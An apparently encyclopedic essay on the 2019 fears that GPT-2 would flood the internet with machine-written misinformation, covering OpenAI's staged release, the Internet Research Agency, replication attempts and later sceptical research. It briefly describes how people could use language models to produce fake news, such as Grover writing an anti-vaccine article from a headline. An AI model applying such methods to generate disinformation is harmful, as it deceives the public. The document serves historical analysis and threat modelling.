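# Machine-written misinformation and bot posting: the 2019 fears about language models and how they compare with later concerns

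## GPT-2 and the online manipulation that came before it

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, introduced it on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI declined to publish the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce false news, impersonations, abusive posts and spam in bulk. It released smaller versions first and the full one nine months later. Researchers and journalists have disagreed about that fear ever since. Some think OpenAI exaggerated it, others think it came a few years too early, and others think it drew attention away from worse harms.

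### How GPT-2 writes

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, wrote the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text, s₁ to sₙ are its words in order, and the upright bar means "given". During training, the program processes real text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to give higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. To write, it picks a next word, adds it to the text and calculates again. For many of the samples in the paper, the researchers had the program draw each word at random from the 40 most probable candidates. Strictly, the units are pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257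 of them and can use at most 1,024 at a time. The procedure doesn't check sentences against the facts, so it can produce a false sentence in the right style as easily as a true one.

The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text. To get pages of decent quality, Radford and colleagues used only those linked from the forum site Reddit, where the link had earned at least three points of approval from other users. They left out links from after December 2017, and also Wikipedia, because many standard tests draw on it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's later report on the release, lists the New York Times, the Washington Post, the BBC and the Guardian among the fifteen most common sources.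 This probably helps explain why GPT-2 could so readily produce text in the style of a news story.

GPT-2's best-known sample is a news story. A person supplied the first two sentences, about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 added nine paragraphs, including quotations from a named biologist at the University of La Paz and a theory of where the animals came from. It also described the unicorns as "four-horned". Radford and colleagues noted that they had picked this sample out of ten, and they also printed samples they had not picked. One of these continues a history of American Civil War soldiers and introduces a captain who was born in 1829, "during the Revolution", and joined the army at about the age of seven.

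OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics that were common in its training pages, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*. It could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. Its typical failures were repetition, sudden changes of topic and mistakes about how the world works, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI did not define "reasonable", so the estimate is loose. A firmer measure is LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 63% right, a record at the time, compared with more than 95% for people.

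GPT-2 was also close to useless outside English. When Radford and colleagues had it translate a French sentence about a man whose free hernia operation would let him work again, it wrote that an "operation gratuity" would not allow him to travel.

Users could adapt GPT-2 to produce a particular kind of text by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of texts with the style, subject or viewpoint they wanted. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon customer reviews and could then generate new reviews with a chosen star rating and product category.

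### Misinformation, disinformation, bots and influence operations

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. In 2016 a 13-year-old girl in Berlin, known as Lisa, claimed that men of Middle Eastern or North African appearance had attacked her, and later admitted that she had made the story up. By then it had spread quickly on social media, and even people who shared it in good faith were spreading misinformation. *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the second volume of a US Senate Intelligence Committee inquiry, published in October 2019, describes the case.

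Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads on purpose to deceive. During the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, spread the story that the United States had made the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, a military site in Maryland. News outlets in the United States and in more than forty non-aligned countries covered it. The same text, including text written by a language model, can be disinformation or merely misinformation, depending on the sender's intent. Russian state channels, for example, kept promoting Lisa's story after German police had debunked it.

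A bot is a social media account run wholly or mostly by a program. Twitter disclosed in January 2018 that more than 50,000 automated accounts with links to Russia had tweeted about the 2016 US election. The Senate Intelligence Committee uses "troll" to mean a real person who posts inflammatory or misleading messages, in this case for pay.

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. It may use bots, trolls, advertisements, stolen documents or a mix of these. The example most people had in mind in early 2019 was the Internet Research Agency.

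### The Internet Research Agency and deepfakes

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that the Russian businessman Yevgeniy Prigozhin funded and directed. Its staff posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 presidential election. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that they worked at the direction of the Russian government to hurt Hillary Clinton's candidacy and help Donald Trump's. Most of their posts, though, were about race, immigration, gun rights and other subjects that already divided Americans, and they targeted African-Americans more than any other group.

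Large numbers of people did this work. When the US Justice Department announced an indictment of the agency in February 2018, it alleged that the agency employed hundreds of people, from creators of fictitious personas to technical and administrative staff, with separate departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation and finance. By July 2016 more than 80 employees were working on the project aimed at the United States. The Senate Intelligence Committee put the agency's running costs at about $1.25 million a month and counted more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. A single Facebook page, Blacktivist, drew 11.2 million engagements. The advertisements that took up much of the early press coverage were a small part of the operation and cost about $100,000 over two years.

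The monthly budget also paid for operations in Russia and dozens of other countries, so dividing it by the number of American posts does not give a price per post. The committee relied largely on the social media companies to identify the accounts, and it acknowledged that nobody knew the full extent of the activity. Counts of posts and engagements also do not measure how many votes the activity changed.

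Some of the work went well beyond writing. Two employees travelled to the United States in 2014 to gather intelligence. Others, posing as American activists, persuaded real people to sign petitions and hand over personal information, and in some cases got the Trump campaign's help in organising rallies. A program that writes paragraphs would have replaced only the writing, but that was a large part of the operation, and the number of posts depended on how many people were employed to write them.

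Automated accounts did a simpler job, mainly spreading content further and faster than the people who wrote it could alone. Researchers at the University of Southern California, whom the Senate Intelligence Committee cites, examined nearly 20 million tweets about the election and estimated that bots may have produced about a fifth of the conversation. They could not tell which country the bots came from, or whether the activity was malicious. The committee described early automation as fairly primitive and easier to detect than what followed. So in 2016, an operator who wanted fresh and varied posts generally had to hire someone to write them, and a program with GPT-2's abilities might make that unnecessary.

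People at the time also worried about deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings in which machine learning imitates a real person's face or voice to show them saying or doing something they never did. Deepfakes had reached the public not long before GPT-2, and OpenAI compared the two. It wrote that people would need to become more sceptical of online text, just as deepfakes called for more scepticism about images. In a footnote, it suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misusing text generators, as some had proposed for deepfakes. Journalists made the same connection. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), an article purely about text, ran under a picture of John F. Kennedy delivering a fake speech.

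### The release, from February to November 2019

In February OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The experiment concerned publication norms, a field's shared expectations about when researchers should withhold work that others could misuse. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had debated such norms for years, and OpenAI thought that artificial intelligence researchers would have to do the same. It also conceded that other groups had the skill to rebuild the model, so withholding it could allow time for discussion but could not keep the technology out of circulation. OpenAI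 promised to return to the subject in six months but set no date for releasing the full model.

In May, OpenAI published the version with 355 million parameters and set out its plan, which it now called staged release. This means publishing a model in steps, from the smallest version to the largest, with time between the steps to look for misuse. Larger versions produce coherent text more reliably, so a small version is less useful to a spammer or propagandist but still gives researchers and the public a model to examine. What they learn from it can inform the decision about the next size up.

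The intervals between releases were meant to help outsiders as much as OpenAI. Researchers could use the time to work on detecting machine-written text, and OpenAI published a large collection of samples from all four versions to help them. Solaiman and colleagues hoped ordinary readers would have time to get used to a world in which it was prudent to mistrust what they read "a little more". Meanwhile, OpenAI gave selected partners in artificial intelligence and security research access to the two largest versions. In May it considered, among other things, that many other groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding that version would achieve little.

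Later accounts tend to make the staged release of GPT-2 look more planned than it was. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November that OpenAI had adopted staged release instead of publishing the full model in February. OpenAI's February post contains no schedule for a staged release, and MIT Technology Review reported the May announcement as a change in OpenAI's stance.

In August, OpenAI released the version with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the full model. It also published the first edition of its report and a template for the legal agreements under which it shared unreleased models. By then, four institutions were studying GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI. Cornell University studied whether the model's text deceived readers, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas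 at Austin examined how well software could detect the model's text, and the University of Oregon examined the model's biases. OpenAI expected to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's finding or a case of misuse led it to reconsider.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November 2019, to headlines such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so GPT-2 was no longer unusually powerful among publicly released models. OpenAI released the full model partly to give other developers an example of a completed staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, had told MIT Technology Review in August that the field would one day need precedents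 for handling high-stakes research, and would have to create them if it had none.

Nobody released a comparable model all at once in February 2019, so there is nothing to compare GPT-2's staged release with. The nine months without visible misuse could mean that the caution worked or that there was little to guard against.

Sources give two sizes for each of the smaller GPT-2 models because OpenAI miscounted the parameters in its original paper and blog posts. It acknowledged the error in a note accompanying the published code. "117M" and "124M" refer to the same model, as do "345M" and "355M". OpenAI's May announcement uses the older numbers.

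| Released in 2019 | Parameters, corrected count | Parameters, original count | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 1,542 million | 100% |

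## Why people in 2019 feared a flood of false and abusive text

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it listed four possible malicious uses of such models: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. Phishing means posing as someone trustworthy to trick people into giving up passwords or other credentials. OpenAI added that there might be uses nobody had thought of yet.

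*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had raised similar worries a year earlier, in a survey of how criminals and governments might misuse AI over the next five years or so. Three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark, the policy director. The lead author, Miles Brundage, later joined OpenAI and helped decide how to release GPT-2.

Much of Brundage and colleagues' argument rests on a trade-off between how many people an attacker can reach and how well the attack works. A generic phishing email takes little effort to send to huge numbers of people, but it fools very few of them. A message tailored to one person works much better, but someone has to research that person and write the message. Automation could make tailored messages nearly as easy to produce as generic ones. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built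 a program that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests, and many targets clicked on the link, which could have been malicious. Brundage and colleagues also described personalised disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts, and "denial-of-information attacks", in which bots put out so much false or distracting material that people struggle to find anything real.

### The argument in five steps

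Put together from the people who made it, the argument for worrying about GPT-2 and its successors goes like this:

1. Language models can write fluent text on almost any topic.
2. This cuts the cost of campaigns that used to need paid writers.
3. Readers cannot tell the text from a person's.
4. Platforms such as Twitter and Reddit cannot filter it out.
5. The text changes what people believe, or drives them out of the conversation.

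The evidence was strongest for fluency, because OpenAI let some journalists try the model. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) included a story GPT-2 wrote from an unfinished sentence: "Russia has declared war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally". GPT-2 continued with Trump firing a missile, then added a Russian statement about the missile's trajectory and a White House complaint about a broken treaty. GPT-2 also continued abusive prompts. When staff at The Verge typed in an antisemitic sentence, it produced more antisemitic text and cited a book that it attributed to Joseph Goebbels, according to *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (Vincent, 2019).

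OpenAI staff told Vincent that GPT-2 had written a well-argued essay on why recycling is bad for the world, but that it wrote this well only a small fraction of the time. Vincent thought its writing was usually easy to identify as non-human.

The claim about cost started from the amount of work behind the Russian campaign of 2016. Adkins and Hibbard (2019), two US Air Force cyber officers, pointed out in *The Coming Automation of Propaganda* that people had to create and manage the accounts, write the posts by hand and spend countless hours reading to find material worth promoting. A language model looked cheap by comparison. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning group fast.ai, estimated the price of building one in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics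 processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed that it would take 80 processors a month. Renting a server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost a little over $50,000. Howard doubled this to allow for trial and error.

The cost of making the model comes to about $100,000, less than a tenth of what the Internet Research Agency spent in a month. But nobody had measured how much labour the model would save. GPT-2 could write posts, but it couldn't open accounts or decide what to promote.

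Even the writing still needed people. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain described a plausible way to divide the work in *Not Your Father's Bots*, a 2019 article for Foreign Affairs that Majalla reprinted. A person writes the opening of a false story, which contains the lie that matters, and GPT-2 writes the rest, which can be inaccurate as long as it stays on topic and sounds enough like a newspaper that the reader accepts the opening. To imitate such a campaign, Kreps and McCain gave a public version of GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report about the seizure of a North Korean ship. They generated 20 continuations and kept the three most convincing, because that version did not always write coherently. A real campaign would have needed fewer writers, but someone would still have had to read the output and choose what to use.

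Kreps and McCain also provided the main early evidence that readers would be fooled. In their survey of 500 people, most readers of each of the three articles found it credible. This doesn't show that readers cannot tell machine-written text from human writing, because every article began with two genuine paragraphs from the New York Times, and Kreps and McCain asked whether the text was credible, not who or what wrote it. OpenAI's February announcement contained no test on readers.

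The claim that platforms would be unable to filter the text was mostly an assumption. Howard told Vincent that machine-written prose could "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, gave a fuller explanation in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* in the same publication. Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Somebody had sent the US Federal Communications Commission large numbers of fake public comments in favour of ending net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The comments were recognisable as fake because nearly all of them followed the same template. Paying people to write different ones would have been slow and expensive. A language model could produce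 any number of short, differently worded comments in support of anything.

This is a good reason to think that filters that look for repeated wording would fail, but platforms had other kinds. Solaiman and colleagues noted that large platforms also rely on metadata, information about a post other than its words, such as how long it took to write or how many accounts share an internet address. For example, a thousand accounts run from one office are suspicious even if their posts are all worded differently. Brundage and colleagues had made the related point that email spam was less of a problem than it might have been, partly because the companies that run email servers had built sophisticated filters.

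The last step, that the text changes beliefs or silences people, had the least evidence. Kreps and McCain warned that foreign governments would be able to influence people quickly and cheaply, but their article reported only whether readers found the stories credible and would share them. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) later tested opinions in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* and found that reading machine-written stories did little to change people's views on policy. Brundage and colleagues had written in 2018 that it was unclear how much political bots shaped public opinion, although there was evidence that bots helped spread false news.

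Some of the feared harm was that people would be drowned out or scared into silence, even if the text persuaded no one. Clark told Vincent that people would "poison discourse on the internet by filling it with coherent nonsense", until people struggled to have real conversations. OpenAI's announcement quoted a description of existing campaigns that used hateful comments and smears to make people "afraid to speak".

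Adkins and Hibbard imagined how this might work with "machine personas", their term for AI that behaves like live users to push a story. In their scenario, somebody posts a fake video of New York police beating a young man to death. The personas vote down anyone who calls it fake and accuse them of supporting a cover-up, so doubters feel like an unwelcome minority. Because social media sites tend to promote posts that get a burst of early approval, a fairly small group of accounts could push the video to thousands of real users.

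The fear of automated abuse is probably the strongest of these fears, because abusive text can be mediocre and still do harm. Someone who receives hundreds of abusive replies may well leave a site even if they suspect that most are automated. But this fear was also conjecture. Paid people and simpler bots did the trolling that OpenAI described, and nobody had shown that a language model would make it worse.

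The argument's weak points matter more for some uses than for others. A spammer needs cheap text that gets past filters, and can make money even if almost everyone ignores it. A false news story has to convince people. Someone who impersonates a colleague may need to fool only one person, but that person knows how the colleague writes.

### Who might misuse the models

In its February post, OpenAI said little about who would produce false and abusive text. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had sorted the possible culprits into three tiers by skills and resources.

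People in the lowest tier have few skills and little money, and may be motivated by ideology or just curiosity. The standard example of the damage they can do is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from the people who talked to it. Trolls fed it offensive phrases until it repeated them, and Microsoft took it down. GPT-2 didn't learn from its users, but people could still give it malicious prompts.

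People in the middle group can program well enough to build a tool, such as a spambot for web forums or a generator of fake news articles. Developers had already built and shared programs that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat platform Discord. These had legitimate uses, but Solaiman and colleagues worried about them because many malicious groups organised on the same platforms.

The top tier consists of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as government-sponsored groups. Security specialists call them advanced persistent threats. Solaiman and colleagues thought these groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. They were also the hardest to observe, and OpenAI admitted it could not devote significant resources to fighting them. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but little sign of anyone acting on it.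 This monitoring could not rule out secret work by governments.

Withholding the model was a poor defence against this top tier, the kind of actor that had first made people worry about online propaganda. Howard thought the most likely misuse was by a foreign power stepping up a disinformation campaign it was already running, and such a power could easily find $100,000. Zelikman, who supported OpenAI's decision, conceded that the governments and large corporations with the most to gain could build their own version. OpenAI expected staged release to affect mainly the lower and middle tiers. Howard expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months to copy the model. He saw some value in that delay, but worried that ordinary people would meanwhile have no access to a tool they might need to defend themselves.

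Solaiman and colleagues also expected the gap between the tiers to shrink. In 2019, getting a language model to produce convincing template messages still took a lot of human oversight. They thought this gave people a reason to build a simple public service for generating text in bulk, which people with no technical skill could misuse. They called this a substantial threat but would not guess when it would arrive.

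### Grover and the fake news article

The most detailed study of how an attacker might use a language model was *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, May 2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It used threat modelling, a method from computer security in which researchers work out what an attacker wants and could do before they design a defence.

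The 2019 paper "Defending Against Neural Fake News" described a contest between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary wants fake news stories that will either go viral, and so earn advertising money, or persuade people of something. The stories must look real to both human readers and the verifier, which tries to sort real stories from fake ones. The verifier can study unlimited real news but has only a few examples of any one adversary's fakes. Platforms are in a similar position, because they get examples when they block a website or account but have few from a new one.

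GPT-2 was an awkward tool for this adversary. It continues whatever text it receives, so a user who wants an article making a particular claim has to write the beginning and hope that the model stays on the subject. Zellers and colleagues built a model called Grover to remove this difficulty. Its largest version had the same design and size as the full GPT-2, but they trained it only on news, 120 gigabytes of it from 5,000 sites. Grover treats an article as five fields and models their joint probability:

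p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The domain is the outlet's web address, and it indirectly sets the style. During training, the researchers randomly split each article's fields into two groups and placed one group after the other, so Grover learned to write any field from any selection of the others. A user fills in some fields and names the one they want. The program adds that field's start marker, and Grover generates words until it produces the end marker.

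In one of the paper's examples, the user supplies a domain, a date and a headline for an anti-vaccine article. Grover writes the body, makes up an author, and then replaces the headline with a more realistic one. The user had to write only a headline, not the opening of the story as in Kreps and McCain's scenario.

Grover was also cheap to build. Zellers and colleagues put the cost at $10,000 for data collection and $25,000 for two weeks of training, and concluded that real adversaries could already afford it. When they had Grover rewrite articles from known propaganda sites, human raters found its versions slightly more trustworthy than the originals.

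The threat model used by Zellers and colleagues covers only the first of the four uses OpenAI feared, and only articles that a model writes from scratch. They said that others should study fake comments, automated conversations and real articles with a few altered sentences. They also did not study how an adversary would get people to read the articles. As far as Zellers and colleagues knew, most online disinformation was still written by hand, and they wanted to prepare for machine-written disinformation before it appeared at scale.

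### "Too dangerous to release"

Most people heard a simpler version of OpenAI's announcement. TechRadar's headline, *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, was typical. OpenAI didn't use the phrase "too dangerous to release" in the announcement, and it acknowledged doubts about withholding the model.

The Next Web traced the misunderstanding to how OpenAI had handled the press. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. About half of the email concerned GPT-2 and the other half the ethics of releasing AI models in general. Many of the resulting articles were careful, but their headlines merged the two subjects. OpenAI representatives later explained that they had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe but had not known it to be dangerous, and that they were more concerned about text generators in general. It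 didn't help that a few journalists had been able to use the full model before OpenAI published its research, as the digital rights group EFF pointed out.

Clark told MIT Technology Review that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he estimated would take "one or two years." His warning was a forecast about later models and should be judged as one, although a reader of the headlines would have taken it for a claim about GPT-2.

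### Whether this was the main fear of 2019

Only a few of the groups worried about AI in 2019 saw machine-written text as their main concern. OpenAI gave it as the main reason for withholding GPT-2, and Zellers and colleagues' paper was entirely about it. Writers on foreign propaganda also took it seriously, but usually as one of several kinds of fakery. Adkins and Hibbard's scenario, for example, begins with a fake video.

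The US Congress was concerned first with video. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes on 13 June 2019, a day after a fake video of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spread on Instagram, as the Associated Press' *‘Deepfakes,’ manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019) reported. In written testimony as a witness, Clark (2019) presented text as one form of increasingly cheap "fake media", alongside images, video and audio. The Register (2019) reported that he also warned the committee about software that could write in the style of a particular person.

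In 2018, Brundage and colleagues explained that they were writing about deliberate misuse of AI because researchers who studied its effects on society had paid more attention to bias, meaning software that unintentionally treats some groups of people worse than others. Solaiman and colleagues found bias in GPT-2 too, which tended to associate the word "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. Two weeks after the deepfakes hearing, Clark appeared before the House Science Committee (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019) alongside Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who is known for research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. Facial recognition also raised worries about surveillance. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make it much cheaper for authoritarian governments to monitor their citizens, and thought that democracies would find this even harder to prevent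 than the corruption of their own public debate.

People concerned with long-term safety worried instead that very capable AI systems might cause serious harm by failing to do what their designers intended. Some of them saw GPT-2 as useful practice. Zelikman called it a "toy example" with real but limited consequences, and thought that before researchers had a far more dangerous model, they should get used to asking whether to publish one.

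## The view that the fear was exaggerated

Many academic language researchers thought from the start that OpenAI was overstating GPT-2's significance. Howard, who shared some of OpenAI's fear, described their reaction as "largely (but not exclusively) negative". They complained mostly about OpenAI's conduct and the size of the advance, and some of them agreed that machine-written text could do harm. After OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public in late 2022, some social scientists made the broader argument that false text would do little extra damage however cheap it became to produce, because few people want it or see it.

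### The complaints of 2019

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called GPT-2 a "science-as-usual step forward" in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He considered it good work but thought any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have produced it within a month or two. He accepted that software for fabricating text posed some risk to society, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained an older type of network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he could not see what OpenAI would achieve by withholding one model if everyone else was developing similar ones.

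Nobody disputed that the method was old. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that there was "no algorithmic contribution". The unicorn story still shocked him, because he remembered searching a dialogue system's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context.

Zelikman, in The Gradient, quantified the improvement using perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is of the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply a passage's last word, the previous record was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score between 1 and 2. So OpenAI had got an unusually good result with ordinary methods, and a propagandist would care only about the result.

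Hugh Zhang, also in The Gradient, thought that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for a malicious person to use directly. He pointed out that a prompt about English-speaking unicorns can hide nonsense, because absurd sentences seem to fit it. His doubts about misuse did not hold up well, since Kreps and McCain used a public version of GPT-2 to produce articles that most readers found credible. His complaint that OpenAI had not compared GPT-2 with other published models was better founded.

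Other critics thought OpenAI wanted publicity. According to Lipton, Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019) reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the partial release a publicity stunt. Lowe agreed that OpenAI, then a non-profit, stood to gain from press coverage, which probably brought in donations. He believed OpenAI's stated reasons, partly because he knew the people, but conceded that outsiders had to take the reasons on trust. One critic had praised DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for releasing its realistic speech generator WaveNet without such fuss. Lowe was less impressed because DeepMind's initial release had not mentioned ethics. Even if OpenAI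 did want attention, it could still have been right about the risk.

On a panel with two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, Anandkumar argued that withholding GPT-2 would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying it. Zhang added that researchers build on each other's published models and cannot check a result if they cannot run the model. Askell and Brundage answered that OpenAI was not confident the model would do more good than harm.

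Howard's arithmetic supports Anandkumar on the second point. Instead of renting servers, a patient buyer could train the model over ten months on one machine with eight graphics cards, for about $20,000 plus some extra for data and mistakes. A government could afford that much more easily than many students could. OpenAI would have had a good answer to Anandkumar if amateur propagandists had taken up each smaller version as it came out, but it looked for them and found little. However, nobody measured how much research the delay prevented either.

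Some people also doubted that propagandists needed GPT-2, since governments already paid people to write fake comments and articles. Lowe replied that automation would let groups that could not hire thousands of writers run large campaigns, and would let governments run much larger ones. He thought the larger campaigns would work because people are heavily influenced by how many others around them seem to share a view. His claim about small groups would be wrong if they still could not run large campaigns years after good text generators became available. His claim about governments depends on people seeing the extra posts, which later sceptics disputed.

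The remaining objection was that defenders needed the model too. Howard thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify and counter it. Zhang argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Society has coped fairly well with Photoshop because people are now familiar with it.

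The Photoshop comparison works better for false news than for abuse, because abuse can drive people away even if they know that a program wrote it. Publishing the model also helps attackers and defenders at the same time. Howard conceded that it would bring misuse sooner, and he ended up undecided. By November OpenAI had accepted part of the argument, saying that it was publishing the full model "to facilitate detection" of GPT-2's output. There would be no need to give defenders the model if detectors built without it worked just as well.

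### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had not worked on language models before, published their own version of the full GPT-2 model. With colleagues, they argued in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that OpenAI's strategy made sense only if the model was hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not.

Gokaslan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-2's training data from the description in OpenAI's paper and removed near-duplicates, very short pages and anything not in English. They then adapted the code for the news generator Grover and trained the model on computers that Google lent them. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, half of Howard's estimate. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most tests of predicting text. They justified publishing it by arguing that large language models were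 the best available tool for detecting text from other language models.

Their success shows that beginners could copy GPT-2 with free computers and code that specialists had already written. They took until August, longer than Lipton's month or two, although Zellers and colleagues had trained Grover, a model of the same size, by May. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary *How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019), OpenAI knew by August of five other groups that had replicated the full model, some of which had also chosen a staged release.

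Connor Leahy, another student, had tried earlier and failed, though he didn't realise it at first. He spent around 200 hours and several hundred euros of his own money, and also used computers lent by Google. On 6 June he announced that he would publish his model on 1 July unless somebody talked him out of it, and he explained his reasons at great length. Clark and two of GPT-2's creators spoke with him for an hour, but he still meant to go ahead. Then he talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

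A week after his announcement, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), Leahy said he would keep the model private. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. He changed his mind because he thought someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then. If they punished caution, laboratories would compete to be less and less cautious. Leahy never said that GPT-2 was dangerous, and his decision is not evidence that it was.

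Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was also much worse than the original. *Addendum* (2019) reports that it had a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, where lower is better, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. That was worse even than the record GPT-2 had broken. Leahy suspected that his model wrote less well than the smallest version OpenAI had published in February. He had used at least as much computing hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, but the paper left out details of the training, and his guesses about them greatly affected the result. This is some evidence that OpenAI's secrecy slowed people down, at least for a few months.

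By May 2024, anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Simon Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024), and much better models were free to download. Sceptics could therefore no longer rely on the cost or difficulty of producing machine-written text to support their view.

### Supply, demand and attention

The best-known argument that the later fears were exaggerated is in Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023). People worried that generative AI (programs that produce text, images, audio or video) would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. *Misinformation reloaded?* argues that all three concerns were overblown.

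Simon and colleagues argued that a larger supply of misinformation would increase consumption only if misinformation were scarce or people wanted more than they could find, and they saw no sign of either. False stories are abundant and free, while good journalism is often behind a paywall, and most false stories already go unnoticed. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that their popularity depends on demand rather than supply. People also have limited attention, which generative AI does not increase.

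The evidence for this comes mainly from studies of what people actually see. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed these studies in the journal Nature. Untrustworthy websites made up 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Counting television as well, fake news sites made up about 0.1% of Americans' media diet. Even these averages overstate what a typical person sees, because a few people see most of it:

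| Content | Heaviest viewers | Their share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts, 2016 | 1% of users | 70% |
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, around the 2016 election | 1% of users | 80% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016–2019 | under 1% of Americans | 85% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, late 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |

On this view, the Internet Research Agency's campaign was less significant than it seemed. Facebook said that the agency's posts had reached as many as 126 million Americans. It also estimated that they made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, but that figure got far less attention. If a language model had let the agency post a hundred times as much, and each post had reached as many people as before, the share would still have been only 0.4%.

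Budak and colleagues also concluded that people mostly look for this material rather than come across it by chance. When the far-right site Parler went offline in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites, and their consumption of fringe content did not fall noticeably. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, people with chronological feeds saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people with algorithmically ranked feeds. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the Nature paper, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

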